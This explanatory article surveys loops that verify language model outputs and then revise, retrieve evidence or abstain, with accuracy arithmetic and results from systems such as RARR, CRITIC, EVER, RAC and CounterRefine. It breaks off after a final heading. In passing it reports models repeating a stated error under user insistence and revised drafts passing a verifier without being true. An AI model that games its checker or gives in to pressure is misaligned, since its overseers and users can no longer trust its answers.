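# Correcting language model outputs by verifying them, then revising, retrieving or abstaining

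## How a generate, check and correct loop works

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT uses one to write its answers. The answers are often right, but the wrong ones tend to sound just as fluent and assured. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, told it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They explain that a model cannot work out a missing birthday from others because birthdays follow no pattern, and that most tests of language models reward guessing by giving a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know".

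A common remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages before it answers. Retrieval reduces hallucination, but as Kalai and colleagues point out, the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing clear. Searching beforehand also does not guarantee that the finished answer agrees with the passages. A generate, check and correct loop therefore checks the draft after the model writes it and uses the result to choose the next step.

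The generator is the model that writes the draft. The verifier judges whether the draft, or one claim in it, is acceptable. It can be a second language model, a small trained classifier, or an ordinary program such as a test suite. A check is grounded when it relies on something outside the generator, such as a retrieved document, a database entry or the output of a program. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2024) divide the work similarly in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, between a critic that comments on the output and a refiner that repairs it. In many systems, the generator also serves as the refiner, with the criticism added to its instructions.

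### The steps

The generator first writes a draft. The system then splits the draft into claims small enough to check individually, because one paragraph can mix true and false statements. Abdaljalil and Serpedin (2026) do this for scientific claims in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They break each claim into minimal conditions and test every condition against the available evidence before supporting the claim, refuting it or abstaining.

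Next the system gathers evidence by searching the web, querying a database or running code. Some sources deserve more weight than others. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that labels each verdict with the level of its source. Code execution ranks highest, followed by academic papers, official documentation and books, web pages, and the model's own memory. The paper's evaluation uses these levels only for later analysis, but a loop could use such a ranking to settle conflicts between sources.

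The verifier then compares each claim with the evidence. Many verifiers treat this as natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or leaves it open. If the verdict takes the form of a score between 0 (contradicted) and 1 (fully supported), two thresholds and a limit on the number of rounds are enough to define the whole loop:

```
draft    = generate(question)
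evidence = search(question)

for round in 1..R:
    score = lowest judge(claim, evidence) over claims in split(draft)
    if score >= high:  return draft                       # accept
    if round == R:     break                              # limit reached
    if score < low:    draft = revise(draft, evidence)    # revise
    else:              evidence += search(weakest claim)  # retrieve

return "could not establish this"                         # abstain
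```

Accepting means releasing the draft. Revising means rewriting it in response to the verifier's finding, and retrieving means searching for more evidence before judging or answering again. Abstaining means declining to answer, or withholding the one claim for which the verifier found no support. The draft gets the score of its weakest claim. This rule is strict, and a milder one would drop the weak claim and keep the rest.

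Using two thresholds lets the system distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims with little evidence either way. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) also uses two thresholds, but with a different action between them. Its system rejects responses that score below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one, and consults an oracle, a costly source of reliable judgements, about the rest. It then uses the oracle's replies to adjust the thresholds. Occasionally the system also consults the oracle about a response it has already accepted or rejected, because it would otherwise get no feedback on those decisions.

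The upper threshold should depend on how bad a wrong answer is relative to an abstention. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, an abstention 0.2 and a right answer 0. If the draft is right with probability q, releasing it has an expected penalty of 1 − q, which is lower than 0.2 only when q exceeds 0.8. The threshold should therefore be 0.8, provided that the score is the probability that the draft is right. Scores from language models usually are not, and if a score is badly calibrated, drafts that score 0.8 may be right far more or far less than 80% of the time.

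Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, give this reasoning a general form. Their survey treats problem solving as a series of decisions about a solution whose true state nobody can observe directly. A controller holds a belief b about that state s and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss:

action = arg min over a of E[L(s, a)], with s drawn from b.

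The available actions are to commit, verify, branch into alternatives, roll back, or abstain. For correction that a verifier triggers, the survey distinguishes two levels. At the level of whole solutions, the system generates K candidates and keeps the one with the highest verifier score. At the level of single steps, the verifier scores the transition from one state to the next, and if

v(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) < γ,

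the system returns to an earlier state and generates again from there. The pseudocode above is a close relative. Its state is the draft together with the evidence, and it has two thresholds where the survey has the single γ, because a factual answer can fail for want of evidence as well as through error.

Cai and colleagues also note that the inequality doesn't determine how to correct an error. A failed check shows that something is wrong, but not which part caused the failure, how far back to go or what to try instead. For a factual answer, splitting the draft into claims provides some of that information. In a long chain of reasoning, finding the place to restart is much harder because later steps build on the faulty one.

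Working systems need more than one number to choose between answering, searching again and abstaining. The controller in *BELIEFRAG* (Pu, 2026) tracks, among other things, whether the retrieved passages conflict and how likely the generator is to answer correctly from them. If the passages conflict or look unreliable, the controller discards the weak ones, rewrites the query and searches again. If the estimated chance of a correct answer is at least 0.50, it answers. Otherwise it searches again only if one more search has at least a 0.10 chance of making the question answerable, and it rewords the query first if the last search found little new information. It abstains when the evidence is inadequate and further searching has little value, not because of low confidence alone.

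### One question, four outcomes

In a second question, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. All three gave a wrong title. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). DeepSeek gave a different title and placed the thesis at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third title and placed it at MIT in 2007.

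In this example, the draft is ChatGPT's answer, the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.8, and the limit is four rounds. The documents are real, but the scores are invented for illustration. The draft makes three claims, about the university, the year and the title. Suppose the first search returns the Microsoft website's entry for the thesis, Kalai (2001), *Better Computers for Better People*, which lists it as technical report CMU-CS-01-132. The entry supports the draft's university but contradicts its year and title. The lowest score is 0.1, so the system revises the draft to "Better Computers for Better People", CMU, 2001.

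That draft agrees with the evidence but is wrong. A verifier that checked only whether the entry supports the title would accept it. A more careful one would detect that the title rests on a single listing, and that the abstract beneath it covers investment strategies, error estimation in machine learning, and search trees, but not better people. It scores the title at 0.6, so the system retrieves more evidence. The second search finds the thesis itself, Kalai (2001), *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, which has the same report number and abstract, and a title page dated 16 May 2001.

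In the third round, the thesis's title page contradicts the draft, so the system revises the draft again. In the fourth, a web listing still conflicts with the title page, but the verifier gives the title page more weight. The score rises to 0.95, and the system accepts the draft.

The system would have abstained if the second search had failed to find the thesis, because the title would have stayed at 0.6 until the rounds ran out. It would also have abstained with a limit of three rounds, even though it had the correct title, because no round would have been left to check it. A version that withholds individual claims could still have reported CMU and 2001.

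### What one round of revision does to accuracy

A loop that can repair wrong answers can also damage right ones. The balance depends on five quantities:

- *a*, the initial accuracy: the share of drafts that are correct before any check;
- *d*, the detection rate: the share of wrong drafts that the verifier flags;
- *p*, the false alarm rate: the share of correct drafts that the verifier flags;
- *f*, the fix rate: the share of flagged wrong drafts that revision makes correct;
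- *b*, the break rate: the share of flagged correct drafts that revision makes wrong.

Suppose the system revises every flagged draft once and leaves the others alone. Wrong drafts make up a share 1 − a of the total. The verifier flags a share d of them and revision repairs a share f of those, for a gain of (1 − a)·d·f. Correct drafts make up a share a, of which the verifier flags p and revision spoils b, for a loss of a·p·b. Hence

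change in accuracy = (1 − a)·d·f − a·p·b.

As an example with round numbers, suppose a generator with 70% accuracy answers 1,000 questions, producing 700 correct drafts and 300 wrong ones. The verifier flags 240 of the wrong drafts (d = 0.8), and revision corrects 120 of those (f = 0.5). The verifier also flags 70 of the correct drafts (p = 0.1), and revision makes 21 of those wrong (b = 0.3). The net gain is 99 correct answers, which raises accuracy to 79.9%.

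If the generator is instead right 98% of the time, with the same verifier and reviser, only 20 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. The verifier flags 16 of them and revision repairs 8. But the verifier also flags 10% of the 980 correct drafts, or 98, and revision spoils about 29 of those. Accuracy falls to about 95.9%. Even if revision repaired every flagged wrong draft (f = 1), it would fix only 16, fewer than the 29 it spoils, so accuracy would still fall. Setting gain equal to loss gives 0.4·(1 − a) = 0.03·a, so the loop breaks even near a = 0.93.

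Several researchers have arrived at this accounting. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separated the chance of keeping a right answer from the chance of repairing a wrong one. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, derive the same formula with the same four rates and rearrange it into a condition on the verifier: revision pays only if

d/p > a·b / ((1 − a)·f).

In the example, d/p is 8, while the right-hand side is 1.4 at an accuracy of 0.70 and 29.4 at 0.98. So as the generator improves, the verifier must become much more discriminating just to keep revision from doing harm.

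Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, combines detection and repair into one correction rate (d·f in the notation used here), and false alarms and damage into one corruption rate (p·b). Revision raises accuracy only if the correction rate exceeds the corruption rate multiplied by a/(1 − a), which is 3 at an accuracy of 0.75 and 19 at 0.95. Reitich applies this to an older published result in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems, and the number correct fell from 191 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so revision could have corrected at most nine, and it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 correct ones.

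The formula is exact for any set of questions once the rates have been measured on it. It is less reliable for prediction, because the rates depend on the combination of models, instructions and tasks. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model answered 500 arithmetic problems, then answered them again after seeing another model's worked solutions. When Mistral supplied the solutions to Llama 3.2, 32 wrong answers became right and 114 right answers became wrong, so accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Llama 3.2 supplied the solutions to Mistral, 263 wrong answers became right and 10 right answers became wrong, so accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

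The fix rate may also depend on the accuracy. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. It reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. A slip is easier to repair than a problem set up wrongly. If this pattern holds generally, f falls as a rises, and the break-even point is below 0.93.

The measured fix rate can also be too high. A grading program marks a response wrong when it cannot find an answer in the text. If the second attempt states the same correct answer in a form the program can read, it counts as a fix. Chen and colleagues therefore separate changes between two readable answers from changes in readability.

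If the rates stayed constant over further rounds, a round that starts at accuracy a would end at a·(1 − p·b) + (1 − a)·d·f. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that under a recursion of this form, accuracy approaches a fixed limit, and the distance to it shrinks by a constant factor each round. Here the limit is d·f/(d·f + p·b), which is again 0.93, and the factor is 0.57. Starting at 70%, accuracy rises to 79.9%, then 85.5%, then 88.8%. A generator that starts at 98% falls towards the same 93%. Most of the benefit comes early, which is one reason to cap the number of rounds, and real systems can level off sooner than the recursion predicts. In the experiments of *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, DeepSeek's correction rate stopped rising after the first round, at 20%, while GPT-3.5's was still rising in the third, at 68%.

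### Revising, abstaining, or both

The system has answered every question so far, but if it can decline, a single accuracy figure no longer describes its performance. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes the two usual measures, which are coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and the error rate on those answers. Selective accuracy is one minus that error rate. The choices compare as follows for the generator with an accuracy of 0.70 and the same verifier.

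| What the system does with a flagged draft | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases it anyway | 700 | 300 | 100% | 70.0% |
| Revises it once and releases it | 799 | 201 | 100% | 79.9% |
| Abstains | 630 | 60 | 69% | 91.3% |
| Revises it once, checks again, abstains on a second flag | 782 | 88 | 87% | 89.9% |

The last row requires one more calculation. After revision, 169 of the 310 flagged drafts are right and 141 are wrong. A second check with the same rates passes about 152 of the right answers and 28 of the wrong ones. The system gives about 180 more answers than it would by abstaining at once, and about 84% of them are correct. This is worthwhile unless one wrong answer does more harm than about five right answers do good, which depends on the use.

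The calculation assumes that the second check is independent of the first, so the verifier has the same detection and false alarm rates on revised drafts as on the originals. Real checks are correlated, which can raise or lower selective accuracy. If revision leaves the substance of an unrepaired answer unchanged and the verifier repeats its verdict, it flags the same 120 wrong answers again, along with 49 right ones that revision had left intact. Coverage then drops to about 80% and selective accuracy rises to 92%. It is more worrying if a generator rewrites its draft to address the verifier's criticism, because the new answer may be more likely to pass the check without being true. If this halves the detection rate on revised drafts, coverage rises to about 93% but selective accuracy falls to 84%.

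Bringing in a different model for the second check helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the entailment task on which many claim verifiers depend, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the effective number of independent votes is

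k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ).

The judges' errors were correlated (φ = 0.39), so the nine judges were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some shared mistakes may partly reflect ambiguous sentences, because the test deliberately included items on which people disagree. But in Kohli's main analysis, differences in item difficulty accounted for only about 7% of the panel's shortfall.

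Shared errors are also common where a judge is most confident. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested language models on the 84 comparisons that one automatic judge got wrong with the most confidence. The models repeated the wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% predicted from their behaviour on similar comparisons. Models learn from overlapping text, so they tend to acquire the same misconceptions. Two verifiers that read the same retrieved page also share any errors on it. In the dissertation example, a different document exposed the false title, which a second verifier reading the Microsoft entry would have confirmed.

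### Grounded checks and rereading

The correlation is likely to be especially strong when the generator checks itself. Chen and colleagues define intrinsic self-correction as a model revising its own answer after its own critique, with no external label or verifier. A model without search can check its claim about the dissertation only against the same weights that produced the false title. It may detect an inconsistency or a slip in arithmetic, since those are visible in the text, but an isolated factual error leaves no such sign.

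A grounded check brings in information that the draft did not contain. In GPT-4 results collected by Cai and colleagues, self-correction lowered the success rate on graph colouring, a puzzle in which a program can test every solution, from 16% to 2%, while feedback from a sound verifier raised it to 38%. On Blocksworld, a planning task, self-correction raised the success rate from 40% to 55%, while feedback from the sound verifier raised it to 87%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and such perfect verifiers are rare outside formal tasks. The comparison supports the narrower point that outside feedback can help a model correct errors that remain after it rereads its own draft.

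Some checks rely less on external evidence than they appear to. To call a verdict grounded, one has to know that it would change if the evidence changed. In Chain-of-Verification, which the same survey describes, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test it, answers them separately and then revises. Answering separately keeps the draft from influencing the answers, but the check is still not grounded if the model answers from memory. Retrieving passages does not guarantee grounding either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* notes that models are often right even when the supplied passages are insufficient, because they answer from memory. Pu likewise warns that the controller's estimate of whether a question is answerable may partly reflect what the generator has memorised.

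### Correcting an answer and changing the model

Everything in the loop happens after training. Pan and colleagues call this post-hoc correction. The system repairs an output without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. This works even when the user has no access to the weights, and the system can cite evidence for each repair. But the model does not learn from the repair. If someone asks about the dissertation again tomorrow, the generator may well write the same false title, and the system must repeat the search and checks.

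Training-time correction uses feedback to change the model's weights, so it affects every later answer, including those that nobody checks. Generation-time correction, as Pan and colleagues call it, uses feedback to steer the model while it is still writing. The categories can share a verifier. For example, a program that tests code can send a faulty answer back for repair and also supply the training signal for a later model.

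Outputs can also be checked against standards other than factual accuracy. Pan and colleagues list unfaithful reasoning and toxic or harmful content among the faults that such systems try to correct. An alignment gap is how far a model's behaviour falls short of a stated standard, such as truthfulness or harmlessness, measured separately from its skill at tasks. A correction that narrows the gap may also reduce that skill, for instance by making the system decline requests it could have handled well. Capability retention is the share of an earlier gain in task performance that remains once correction is applied. If further training had raised a model's score on a coding test from 60 to 80, and the score with correction switched on were 76, the system would have kept 16 of the 20 points, a retention of 80%.

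## The case for correcting against outside evidence

Many factual errors, like the false dissertation title, persist because the generator lacks a piece of information. A check against outside evidence can supply that information, which makes the error correctable.

If that is right, the same loop should correct more errors when it can search than when it works from memory, and it should gain little from evidence the generator has already read. Experiments since 2023 mostly support both predictions, though they also show that evidence can turn correct answers into wrong ones.

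### From research and revision to warnings

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2023) edits the finished output of a text generator to agree with web pages. A language model first writes questions about everything in the passage that needs support. For each question, the system runs a Google search and keeps the most relevant snippet. It then prompts the model to judge whether the snippet and the passage imply the same answer, and uses a separate prompt to edit the passage only if they disagree. The system discards unusually large edits.

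These restrictions help preserve the draft's intent. On factual answers from Google's PaLM model, RARR raised the share of sentences that human annotators could attribute to the evidence from 35.4% to 43.4%, and kept the original intent of 90% of the passages. An earlier editor, EFEC, reached 48.3% but kept the intent of only 16%, often because it cut a passage down to one sentence.

Gao and colleagues stress that a sentence can match a source and still be false. In one of their examples, the draft included the claim that California produces the most peaches. A search for that sentence found an article that supported it. A search using the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article, which named South Carolina.

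In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) added evidence from other tools, such as a code interpreter, and let the model revise its answer more than once. The model drafts an answer, then writes search queries or runs a program. The system adds the results to the prompt, and the model criticises its draft and rewrites it. On factual questions, this process repeats for up to three rounds and ends early if the answer stops changing.

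*Self-RAG* (2023) trained the generator to do the checking itself by producing special tokens that mark whether it should retrieve, whether a passage is relevant, whether the passage supports the text fully, partly or not at all, and whether the answer is useful. A separate critic model inserts these tokens into the training data, which *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) puts at over 150,000 examples. After training, the generator produces the tokens without the critic, and the system uses them to choose between candidate continuations. The evidence still comes from outside, but the same model generates the text and evaluates it. Corrective RAG, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), grades the retrieved documents instead and searches the web if none is good enough.

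*EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) checks each sentence before the model writes the next, because one early error can lead to several more. The system picks out the factual details in a sentence, such as a date or an occupation, and turns each into a yes/no question. It labels each detail true, false or lacking enough information. It then revises details that the evidence contradicts, rewrites sentences that lack support, and checks again. If support is still missing, the system abstains from answering a short question, or marks the sentence in a longer text as "not sure".

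Correcting answers against outside evidence can reduce unnecessary abstention. On trivia questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo with Google results and an instruction to admit ignorance abstained 10% of the time and answered 81.3% of the remaining questions correctly. With EVER, it abstained 4% of the time and answered 84.9% of the rest correctly. EVER's "not enough information" label was also fairly reliable. Annotators checked 300 of these verdicts on biographies and found that the evidence was in fact sufficient in 11%.

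### The same loop with and without search

Gou and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues, also ran their loops without the search engine, so the model had to supply the evidence from memory. The first three rows of the table below give the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer. The last two give FactScore, the percentage of claims in a biography that Wikipedia supports.

| Loop and task | Model | Before correction | Corrected from memory | Corrected with search |
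|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gou and colleagues, AmbigNQ | ChatGPT | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| Gou and colleagues, TriviaQA | ChatGPT | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Gou and colleagues, HotpotQA | ChatGPT | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| Kang and colleagues, biographies | Llama 2 7B | 36.8 | 46.7 | 76.9 |
| Kang and colleagues, biographies | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.8 | 75.2 | 94.5 |

Search produced most of the gain in every row. The models are old, and the biography figures probably make the method look better than it is, since a Google search for a person with a Wikipedia page will often return the page that the grader uses. But the pattern also holds on the question sets, where the grader compares answers with a fixed reference.

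Tools help less when the model's error is not a missing fact. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.0% without the code interpreter and to 78.2% with it. On SVAMP, a simpler set, the accuracy of the older model text-davinci-003 fell from 84.0% to 80.7% with or without the interpreter. Running a program can expose a crash or an absurd result, but a program that solves the wrong problem may still run without error. Gou and colleagues also applied their loop to toxic text and report that it cut the probability of toxic output from ChatGPT by 79.2%.

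In the same experiments, ChatGPT's AmbigNQ score rose to 62.0% when the loop processed every answer, and to 69.6% when it corrected only the wrong ones. By this rough measure, evidence could have added nearly 18 points, but the loop lost almost 8 of them by changing answers that were right.

### Checking individual claims

In *RAC*, Li and Flanigan (2025) compared generators that did and did not retrieve documents before answering. Their system splits the output into single facts, retrieves documents once, corrects the facts against those documents, and uses the corrected list to rewrite the original text.

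The gains depended on whether the generator was given retrieved documents before writing. Without prior retrieval, correction raised the FactScore of Llama 2 7B's biographies from 48.7% to 79.8%. With prior retrieval, the score started at 90.2%, and correction against the same documents added only 1.3 points. GPT-4o gained 4.1 points without prior retrieval and 0.2 with it. A high starting score leaves less room for improvement, but the documents also provided less new information the second time.

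Li and Flanigan found that without prior retrieval, it worked best to send every fact to the correction step. With prior retrieval, most facts were already right, and sending every fact to correction introduced new errors. In that case, a verifier first labels each fact true, false or not mentioned, and the system corrects only the false ones. This fits the break-even calculation, in which false alarms do more harm as the generator improves.

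The same caution helped on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. GPT-3.5 Turbo with retrieval scored 67.2% on one automatic measure that compares each answer with lists of true and false ones. RAC raised this to 70.4%, while RARR lowered it to 63.3%, CRITIC to 61.8% and EVER to 55.7%. On 100 questions from LongFact, which asks for long, detailed answers, GPT-4o gained under two points, well within the margin of error. One author also reviewed 100 TruthfulQA answers and found faults in ten. Four of these came from bad retrieval, and only one was an error introduced by correction.

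RAC keeps facts that the documents do not mention, because removing them gave worse results in early trials. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, instead tell the reviser to remove claims it cannot verify. Their system also handles conflicting evidence differently, by building a graph in which each claim and each retrieved passage is a variable that can be true or false. Every claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, and a passage from a reliable source starts at 0.99. A language model or a smaller classifier estimates how likely each passage is to support or contradict each claim and each other passage.

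From these links, the system computes P(a), the probability that claim a is true given all the evidence. It labels the claim true if P(a) is above 0.5, false if below, and unverified if exactly 0.5. The reviser receives the false and unverified claims, along with every passage linked to a false claim. RAC, by contrast, gives its reviser no information about how the passages relate to one another. The loop repeats until the share of supported claims reaches a target or stops rising.

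Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested FactCorrector on 200 answers from VELI5, a set they built from Reddit explanations and deliberately flawed model answers. It raised the share of supported claims by an average of 0.21 across four models, for example from 0.78 to 0.97 with Llama 3.3 70B. RAC raised the share by 0.16. Having a model correct the answers from memory raised it by 0.17, which weakens the case for evidence on this dataset. The researchers suggest that the models had seen similar Reddit text in training. On biographies, correction from memory made two of the four models less accurate, while FactCorrector improved all four.

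These scores have a further weakness, because the tool that measures the share of supported claims is also the critic inside the loop. In a small but more independent human study of 30 answers, FactCorrector corrected 67.4% of the wrong claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the right ones. The average answer had 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 right ones, so the system repaired about 1.6 claims per answer and lost about 1.2. The reviser may have dropped some of the lost claims rather than made them false, which would do less harm.

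Another test used 100 true claims, each with both supporting and conflicting passages. The system wrongly changed the meaning of 13% to 40% of them, depending on the model. A system can use outside evidence to correct errors only if it can identify which evidence is reliable.

### Searching for evidence against the draft

If rereading the same documents adds little, a system that has already searched needs a different search. *CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) uses the draft answer to build one. An ordinary retrieval system first reads up to five snippets and drafts a short answer. A second pass repeats the original query, then adds the draft answer to it in quotation marks. For questions about people, places, dates and numbers, it also searches for the draft answer alone. If the draft gives the wrong year, a search that includes that year may turn up a page that contradicts it.

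The model then sees all the snippets and must choose to keep or revise the draft. The program uses fixed rules to reject a revision if the model cites no snippet, if the new answer shares too few words with the snippet, or if the answer has the wrong form, such as a reply to a "when" question that contains no date. These rules don't apply when the model keeps the draft, so the system favours the original answer.

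On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, adding the extra pass to the system raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's share of correct answers from 63.7% to 67.7%. GPT-5's share rose from 67.3% to 73.1%, but those figures deserve less weight because the paper also reports F1 scores of 58.6% and 72.1% for GPT-5, and under SimpleQA's definition F1 cannot be lower than the share correct. On 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents, exact matches rose by four points for Claude and three for GPT-5.

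In the SimpleQA run with Claude, the second pass corrected 180 answers, about 11% of those that were not correct at first, and spoiled 8, or 0.3% of those that were. Few correction loops do so little harm, although most of the errors remained. In one successful correction, the first answer named Collin Roesler as the 2018 winner of an oceanography award, and the second search found a list of winners that named Annick Bricaud.

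The harmful revisions tended to rely on a closely related fact. For example, when asked who appointed Mirza Hameedullah Beg as Chief Justice of India, the system first gave the right answer, President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed. It then found text that linked the appointment to Indira Gandhi's government and changed the answer to Gandhi. The rules did not reject the new answer because a snippet supported it and it had the right form.

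### Clinical notes and the problem of measuring success

Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues tested correction on medical notes in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (October 2026). They had two models write notes from the same 250 synthetic conversations between doctors and patients. One was a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which they trained for the task and ran on a single consumer computer. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they treated as their frontier model. The two conditions differed only in which model wrote the notes.

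Each note has four sections, covering what the patient reports, what the examination found, the assessment and the plan. Four evaluators, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare the claims with the transcript, look for missing facts, check that the sections fit together, and classify any unsupported claims. The system accepts a note only if

- factual accuracy is at least 0.90;
- completeness is at least 90%;
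- structural fidelity, the score for how well the sections fit together, is at least 0.60;
- the note contains no critical hallucination, meaning an unsupported claim that the evaluator rates as critical.

If a note fails, the generator revises it, but the program replaces only the sections the feedback concerns. Without this rule, the small model would damage one section when asked to fix another, for instance by copying the plan into the assessment. Telling it to leave the good sections alone did not work well enough.

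| Rounds allowed | Small model, accepted | GPT-4.1, accepted | Small model, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no revision) | 26.8% | 74.8% | 0.536 |
| 2 | 66.0% | 95.6% | 0.511 |
| 3 | 75.2% | 98.4% | 0.503 |
| 4 | 79.2% | not run | 0.504 |
| 5 | 83.2% | not run | 0.502 |

Over the five rounds, critical hallucinations in the small model's notes fell from 26 to 6 and completeness rose by 12.7 points. Structural fidelity fell from 0.803 to 0.777, so the loop did not help the model put facts in the right place.

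The acceptance rates are not evidence that the notes improved, because the loop revises each note until the evaluators accept it. A gate that accepted 26.8% of the remaining notes at random in each round would have accepted 79% after five rounds, not far below the actual 83.2%. A random gate that accepted 74.8% per round would reach 98.4% after three rounds, the same as the figure for GPT-4.1.

Fatehi and colleagues therefore turned to the reference notes that came with the conversations, which none of the evaluators had used. They measured agreement with ROUGE, a family of scores for word overlap. Revision moved the small model's notes away from the references, as the last column of the table shows. Among the 183 notes that went through more than one round, the completeness score rose in 176 while ROUGE-L fell in 165. The researchers explain that their evaluator gives higher scores to notes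 that list every fact, whereas the reference notes are selective. The gate would have accepted only 32.4% of the reference notes.

The other comparison, with a limit of three rounds, was more favourable, as the 188 notes that the gate accepted had an average ROUGE-L of 0.518, against 0.456 for the 62 it rejected. The verdicts therefore correlate with a measure outside the evaluators' scoring. This is better evidence that the verifier can sort notes than that revision improves them. ROUGE does not distinguish useful extra detail from padding, and no clinician judged the notes. The fall in critical hallucinations also depends on the evaluator that supplied the feedback.

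The study also differs from the search experiments in that the generator already had the transcript, so the check brought in no new document. The check added a much larger model's judgement about what the note had missed or invented, which may account for much of the small model's gain.

The 62 rejected notes were then sent to GPT-4.1. The combined system produced acceptable notes for 249 of the 250 conversations, compared with 246 for GPT-4.1 alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of GPT-4.1's failures occurred because its provider's content filter blocked transcripts about trauma and self-harm, which the small model handled. The combined system cost 1.74 times as much because the extra rounds required more calls to the evaluators.

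### Finding evidence and using it

One objection is that a system can find the right document and still give the wrong answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (November 2026), Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly examined where correction fails. They recorded wrong answers that four models gave from memory, put each answer back into the conversation, and varied the evidence the model received.

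In the first experiment, the models could not search. They received either related passages without the answer or passages that contained it. Even when the conversation included a confident statement of the model's earlier error, the passages with the answer raised accuracy by 83.4 points on average. Three of the four models (Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss) then answered at least 92% of the questions correctly. This strongly supports the claim that the right evidence makes errors correctable.

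The fourth model, Nemotron, shows that this does not always follow. When it was given the answer with no mention of its earlier error, it was right 73.2% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 57.2% after a confident statement of the error, and to 40.3% when the user insisted on the error.

When Qwen3.5 and Nemotron searched for themselves, increasing the number of results per search from five to twenty raised the share of relevant documents found by 8.6 points but changed accuracy by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than five points either way. In a smaller test on about 25 questions, a page containing the answer was placed at the top of the first results, but the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the episodes.

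Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt worked much better. Compared with an irrelevant passage, it raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. But in 19 of 51 episodes, Nemotron kept searching until it reached the 20-round limit and gave no answer. Of its 26 readable answers, 21 were correct. A rule that stops the search once the evidence is sufficient might therefore help Nemotron more than a better search engine would.

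The wording of the earlier error also affected how often the models abstained. In one version, the assistant had said "The answer is" followed by the error. In another, the user was certain of the error and asked the model to confirm it. The table gives the percentage-point change in abstention when the passages did not contain the answer.

| Model | Assistant stated the error confidently | User insisted on the error |
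|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | −31.9 | −1.5 |
| gpt-oss | −6.7 | +41.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | −6.7 | +21.1 |
| Nemotron | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Abstaining is usually the right response to such passages, so the first column is concerning. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when the error was not in the conversation. When the conversation stated the error confidently, Gemma repeated it on 160 of those questions. Nemotron barely changed because it almost never abstained.

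Pressure from the user made gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 more cautious, but when the passages did contain the answer, it also lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss from 94.9% to 82.4%. In that case, gpt-oss repeated the error in only 4.7% of its responses, but its abstention rate rose from 0.4% to 8.3%. Pagadala and colleagues caution that this version changed both the speaker and the request, so a model may have been declining to confirm a claim rather than giving in to pressure.

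The result matters for any loop that shows the model its own draft during revision, as CRITIC and CounterRefine do. The draft resembles the earlier answers in this experiment, so it may make the model less likely to abstain when the search finds nothing useful. Telling the model to treat the earlier answer as a hypothesis did not consistently help in a small follow-up test. An alternative is to have the model answer the checking questions without seeing the draft, as in Chain-of-Verification.

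## The case that revision repairs little

In the experiments with and without search, most of the gain came from the evidence, and models that revised from memory usually improved little. Sceptics go further, arguing that early reports of models correcting themselves relied on flawed comparisons, and that many models fail to repair an error even after receiving a description of it from a reliable check.

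### Rereading without new information

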